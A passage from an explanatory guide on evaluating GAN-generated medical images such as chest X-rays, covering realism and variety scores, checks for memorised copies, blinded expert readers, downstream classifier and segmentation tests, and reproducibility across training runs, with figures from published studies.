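Using the same two sets of 1,000 images, the team computes density to measure realism and coverage to measure variety, then computes both for 1,000 real training X-rays as a baseline. Suppose the GAN matches the baseline on density, but its coverage is 0.70 and the baseline's is 0.96. The generated images look right, but 30% of the reference X-rays have no generated image nearby. If most of those X-rays show pneumonia, the GAN is missing the kind of image the team wants more of. The team should then turn off any truncation, and retrain if the gap remains.

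These scores can still miss medically important errors. In *Assessing the Ability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on simulated medical images, including mammogram textures and ultrasound speckle, whose statistics they knew exactly. The generated images looked realistic and matched several basic statistics, but several per-image statistics that matter for medical assessment were wrong.

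The team can run a similar check on a quantity that doctors use, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. It could measure this ratio in 200 real and 200 generated X-rays and compare the two distributions. If the generated hearts are too wide on average, the classifier could learn false anatomy from them, even if the KID is good.

### Look for copies

For each of 1,000 generated X-rays, the team finds the most similar of the 5,000 training X-rays. It does the same for the 1,000 reference X-rays, which cannot be copies. If the generated images lie closer to the training set than the reference images do, the GAN is probably copying.

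Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023), in *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images*, ran this check on a StyleGAN trained on 5,216 chest X-rays, nearly as many as in the hypothetical dataset. They measured similarity by pixel correlation. The average highest correlation was 0.844, but this means little on its own because different people's chest X-rays look much alike.

Their results for brain scans show why this step cannot be skipped. On the smaller of two brain datasets, a diffusion model had a much better FID than StyleGAN (15.9 versus 44.9). But its average highest correlation was 0.985, compared with 0.930 for StyleGAN, and Akbar and colleagues describe its images as more or less copies of specific training images.

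The team searches for copies of training images by both pixel correlation and feature distance, and inspects the 50 closest pairs from each search. If any generated X-ray reproduces a real patient's, the team cannot safely share the images. Copies are also useless for enlarging the training set, because the classifier has already seen the originals.

### Ask blinded readers

The team asks four radiologists to each label 100 X-rays, 50 real and 50 generated, shown in random order. It draws the generated images at random, without discarding bad ones. With 400 answers, guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. The standard error would be somewhat larger if the radiologists saw the same images.

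Random selection matters because curation changes what the readers are judging. In *AI-powered hierarchical classification of ampullary neoplasms*, experts reviewed 2,000 generated endoscopy images for each of two classes and kept 1,000. Curation is a reasonable way to build a training set, but the resulting gain in classification comes from both the GAN and the experts' selection. A report should state what share of images the experts rejected.

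Woodland and colleagues used five medical specialists and only 20 images per generator. They proposed comparing how often each reader calls real images real with how often that reader calls generated images real, which accounts for readers who favour one answer. Their design is sound, but at least one published p-value cannot be right. For one liver generator, they reported a p-value of 0.424, which is impossibly large given that the five readers called 66% of the real images and 20% of the generated ones real.

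If the radiologists do much better than chance, the reasons they give are more useful than their score. Woodland and colleagues' best chest X-ray generators produced errors in support devices and central lines, which are tubes placed in patients. If such a flaw appears mostly in images labelled "pneumonia", the classifier could learn to detect the flaw instead of the disease. The team would then have to fix the GAN or generate both classes in equal proportions.

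Expert accuracy near 50% in telling generated images from real ones does not justify using the generated images. In *Histopathological Assessment of Myocardial Ischemia-Reperfusion Injury Using Transformer-Based Artificial Intelligence*, two pathologists judged whether 200 tissue images, half of them generated, were real, and were right 47.3% of the time. Adding generated images to the training set raised the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, from 0.978 to 0.982, but the increase was not statistically significant.

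### Run the downstream test

A downstream test measures directly whether the generated images help with the task. The team trains the same classifier in four ways:

1. on the 5,000 real X-rays
2. on the real X-rays with ordinary augmentation, such as small rotations and shifts
3. on the real X-rays with ordinary augmentation, plus 5,000 generated X-rays
4. on 5,000 generated X-rays alone

It trains each version five times from different random starting points and tests all of them on the 1,000 untouched real X-rays. The third version has to beat the second, because ordinary augmentation takes almost no effort. The fourth shows how much of the real data's information the GAN has captured.

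The test set limits what the team can conclude. It contains 200 pneumonia cases, so if a classifier finds 80% of them, that figure has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, and a one-point gain would be no reason to use the GAN. If possible, the team should also test on X-rays from another hospital. *RoentMod*, which alters chest X-rays to create new training images, reports results on held-out patients and on separate datasets.

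### GAN-train, GAN-test and classification accuracy

Researchers also use downstream tests to compare generators. *How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018) defines two scores for generators that take class labels. GAN-train is the accuracy of a classifier trained on generated images and tested on real ones. It drops if the generated images are unrealistic, too similar to each other or in the wrong class. GAN-test is the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones. It reflects realism but not variety, because a generator that copied one training image perfectly would score very well.

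The table shows their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. SNGAN limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change. PixelCNN++ generates images one pixel at a time and is not a GAN.

| Training images | FID | GAN-train | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.4 | 69.4% | – |
| SNGAN | 15.6 | 45.0% | 59.4% |
| WGAN-GP | 15.6 | 26.7% | 40.4% |
| PixelCNN++ | 141.9 | 4.8% | 27.5% |

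SNGAN and WGAN-GP have the same FID, but SNGAN's images are much better for training a classifier. Five people who compared pairs of images from the two GANs could not see the difference either. They preferred SNGAN's image in 230 of 500 trials, which is consistent with guessing.

Shmelkov and colleagues also tested augmentation with small datasets. They trained SNGAN on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then trained a classifier on those images and an equal number of generated ones. The classifier's accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 80.9% when it was trained on the real images alone. Adding generated images also reduced accuracy with 2,500 and 10,000 real images. The experiments used general photographs and a 2018 GAN, but the hypothetical team also has 5,000 images and should not assume that its GAN will help.

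The Classification Accuracy Score (CAS) is the same test as GAN-train. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* applied it to large ImageNet generators. The table gives the share of real photographs for which the classifier's first choice was the correct class.

| Training images | FID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.47 | 73.1% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 38.05 | 54.8% |
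| BigGAN-deep | 11.78 | 42.7% |

BigGAN-deep had a much better FID than VQ-VAE-2, but its images were worse for training a classifier. Results for individual classes showed where it failed. The classifier trained on its images recognised no real photographs in four classes, including hot-air balloons and spatulas.

The best generator for replacing real data may not be the best for adding to it. A classifier trained only on BigGAN-deep's images was most accurate when they were generated with little truncation, which keeps variety high. But when generated images were added to real ones, only heavily truncated images helped, and they raised the classifier's top-five accuracy by just 0.2%. Heavy truncation produces clean, typical images, which may do less harm when the real photographs already provide variety.

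CAS also misses some failures. A generator that memorised its training set would score as well as the real data. A generator that mixed real-looking images with pure noise could too, because the noise would not necessarily stop the classifier from learning the classes. The check for copies and the realism scores are therefore still necessary.

### FID and readers against segmentation

Skandarani, Jodoin and Lalande (2023), in *GANs for Medical Image Synthesis*, compared FID and expert judgement with a downstream test on medical images. They trained six kinds of GAN on heart MRI slices, liver CT slices and photographs of the retina, in about 1,500 training runs. Every GAN generated each image together with an outline of the organ, except SPADE, which generated images to fit a given outline. They used 10,000 generated images to train a U-Net, a network that draws such outlines, and tested it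 on real scans. They measured its accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true outlines match and 0 when they do not overlap.

The table shows the two strongest GANs.

| Dataset | GAN | FID | Dice, generated images only | Dice, real images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart MRI | StyleGAN | 24.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Heart MRI | SPADE | 41.54 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Liver CT | StyleGAN | 29.06 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
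| Liver CT | SPADE | 47.62 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Retina | StyleGAN | 23.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Retina | SPADE | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

On the liver scans, the GAN with the better FID was far less useful. Skandarani and colleagues suspect that SPADE reached an FID of 1.09 on the retina images because it memorised its 54 training images. FID separated the strongest GANs from the weakest but could not rank the good ones by usefulness.

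Four heart specialists, each with more than 15 years of experience, judged 100 real and StyleGAN heart images and were right 60% of the time. Although the StyleGAN images looked realistic, adding them to the real heart scans worked no better than ordinary augmentation, with both giving a Dice score of 0.90. The two methods also scored the same on the retina scans, and neither beat the unaugmented real images on the liver scans.

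### What downstream tests show overall, and how they mislead

Folguera-Profitós and colleagues collected downstream results from their 160 studies. Segmentation networks trained only on synthetic images had a median Dice score 10.2% lower than those trained on real images. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised the median accuracy of classifiers by 4.3%, but the median Dice score by only 1.2%.

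These are relative changes, so a classifier with 80% accuracy would rise to about 83.4%, not 84.3%. The medians give small and large studies equal weight, and the reviewers had serious or moderate concerns about bias in 100 of the 160 studies. The comparison is also with the original real data, so the 4.3% does not show how much GANs add to ordinary augmentation, and in Skandarani and colleagues' experiments GANs added almost nothing to it.

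Accuracy is a poor metric when one class is rare. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* adds 6,500 generated melanomas to about 20,000 real skin images, and the classifier's accuracy rises from 85.07% to 98.27%. But the test set has 1,960 benign images and 40 melanomas, so a classifier that always answered "benign" would score 98%.

The published accuracy and F1 scores, the latter combining precision and recall for melanoma, imply that the first classifier found about 30 of the 40 melanomas, while the one trained with generated images found about 6. The AUC, which does not depend on a decision threshold, rose from 0.925 to 0.945. With 40 melanomas, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, so the increase could be chance. The hypothetical team should therefore report the share of pneumonia cases found and the share of false alarms alongside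 the AUC.

### Repeat the training

The team's first GAN could be unusually good or bad by chance. Lucic and colleagues studied this by comparing seven GAN variants, all with similar networks, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They gave every variant the same budget:

1. Choose 100 random combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and train the variant with each.
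2. Every five epochs, compute FID from 10,000 generated and 10,000 test images, and keep the best score from each run.
3. Take the best combination and train it 50 more times from different random starting points.

Reproducing the study would take one graphics processor about 6.85 years. Lucic and colleagues concluded that most variants could reach similar FIDs with enough tuning, and that a weaker algorithm with a large computing budget could beat a better one with a small budget. However, the FIDs were not very similar on CelebA, where the tuned variants' averages ranged from 30.0 to 65.6. No variant performed best on every dataset, and WGAN-GP was the best of the seven on CelebA but the worst on MNIST.

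Scores also varied with the random starting point. On CIFAR-10, the FID of the least-squares GAN had a standard deviation of 47.5 across reruns, probably because some runs failed completely. Lucic and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the distribution of scores for a fixed computing budget instead of the single best score.

A team comparing two GAN designs should try the same number of settings for each, perhaps ten, and then retrain each design with its best settings at least three times. If the ranges of the retrained scores overlap, the team has no good evidence that one design is better. This process takes a lot of computing power. Akbar and colleagues, for example, needed three days on eight high-end graphics processors to train each StyleGAN. A team with less computing power can train one published design three times with its default settings, but it cannot then claim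 that this design is better than others.

### Do not borrow scores from other papers

Comparing the team's GAN with published scores is unreliable because the same model can score very differently from one paper to another. Kang, Shin and Park (2022) report in *StudioGAN* that BigGAN's FID on CIFAR-10 was 14.73 in the original paper, 7.27 in a later one and 4.16 in their own library, which implements 30 GANs in one framework. They suspect that differences in hyperparameters and small details of the code explain the gap. Many papers also do not state which part of a dataset they used as the reference.

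Some differences in scores arise after training. BigGAN uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance. There are several ways to estimate those statistics when the network generates images. Kang and colleagues tried three of these methods on one BigGAN trained on ImageNet and got FIDs of 8.54, 10.23 and 10.86.

Even with a shared library, Kang and colleagues could not reproduce some published results. For SAGAN, another ImageNet GAN, they measured an FID of 51.82, while the original paper reported 18.28. If the team wants to compare its GAN with a published model, it has to score that model's images itself.

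### Use the losses only for diagnosis

The team records both losses in every run but uses them only to detect failed runs, such as those where a loss diverges or the discriminator's loss stays near zero. It chooses the checkpoint by KID on the reference set.

*A hybrid ConvNeXt-ViT framework with differential evolution optimization for breast cancer classification* instead stops training once the discriminator's accuracy has stayed near 50% for ten epochs. That signal is as ambiguous as a discriminator loss of 1.386.

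### Tables and time series

If the team had patient records instead of X-rays, it would still split the data by patient, compute a real-versus-real baseline, look for copies and run a downstream test. It would have no standard feature extractor, however, so it would need other comparisons:

- the distribution of each column, and the correlation between each pair of columns
- the share of generated rows that break a known rule, such as a discharge date before the admission date
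- the accuracy of a classifier trained to separate real rows from generated ones

The team would start the copy check by putting all the columns on a common scale, so that income in dollars does not outweigh age in years.

For time series, the team would also compare how each value depends on earlier ones, because a generator can match the real distribution of heart rates and still produce impossible jumps from one minute to the next. Researchers used a downstream test on such data before they used one on ImageNet. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* credits a 2017 paper on medical time series with an approach called "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real", the same idea as GAN-train. If the team wants to predict future events, its test data should come from a later period than its training data.

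### What a report should contain

- the number of real images in each part of the data, how the team split them, and which part served as the reference set
- the number of generated images, any truncation or manual selection, and the share of images rejected
- the feature extractor, resizing method, file format and software versions
- at least one distance and separate scores for realism and variety, each beside its real-versus-real baseline
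- the closest generated and training images, with the same comparison for held-out images
- the number and expertise of the readers, what they knew, and their errors on both real and generated images
- downstream results on real test data, compared with ordinary augmentation, with confidence intervals
- the number of settings tried and training runs completed, with the spread of scores as well as the best one
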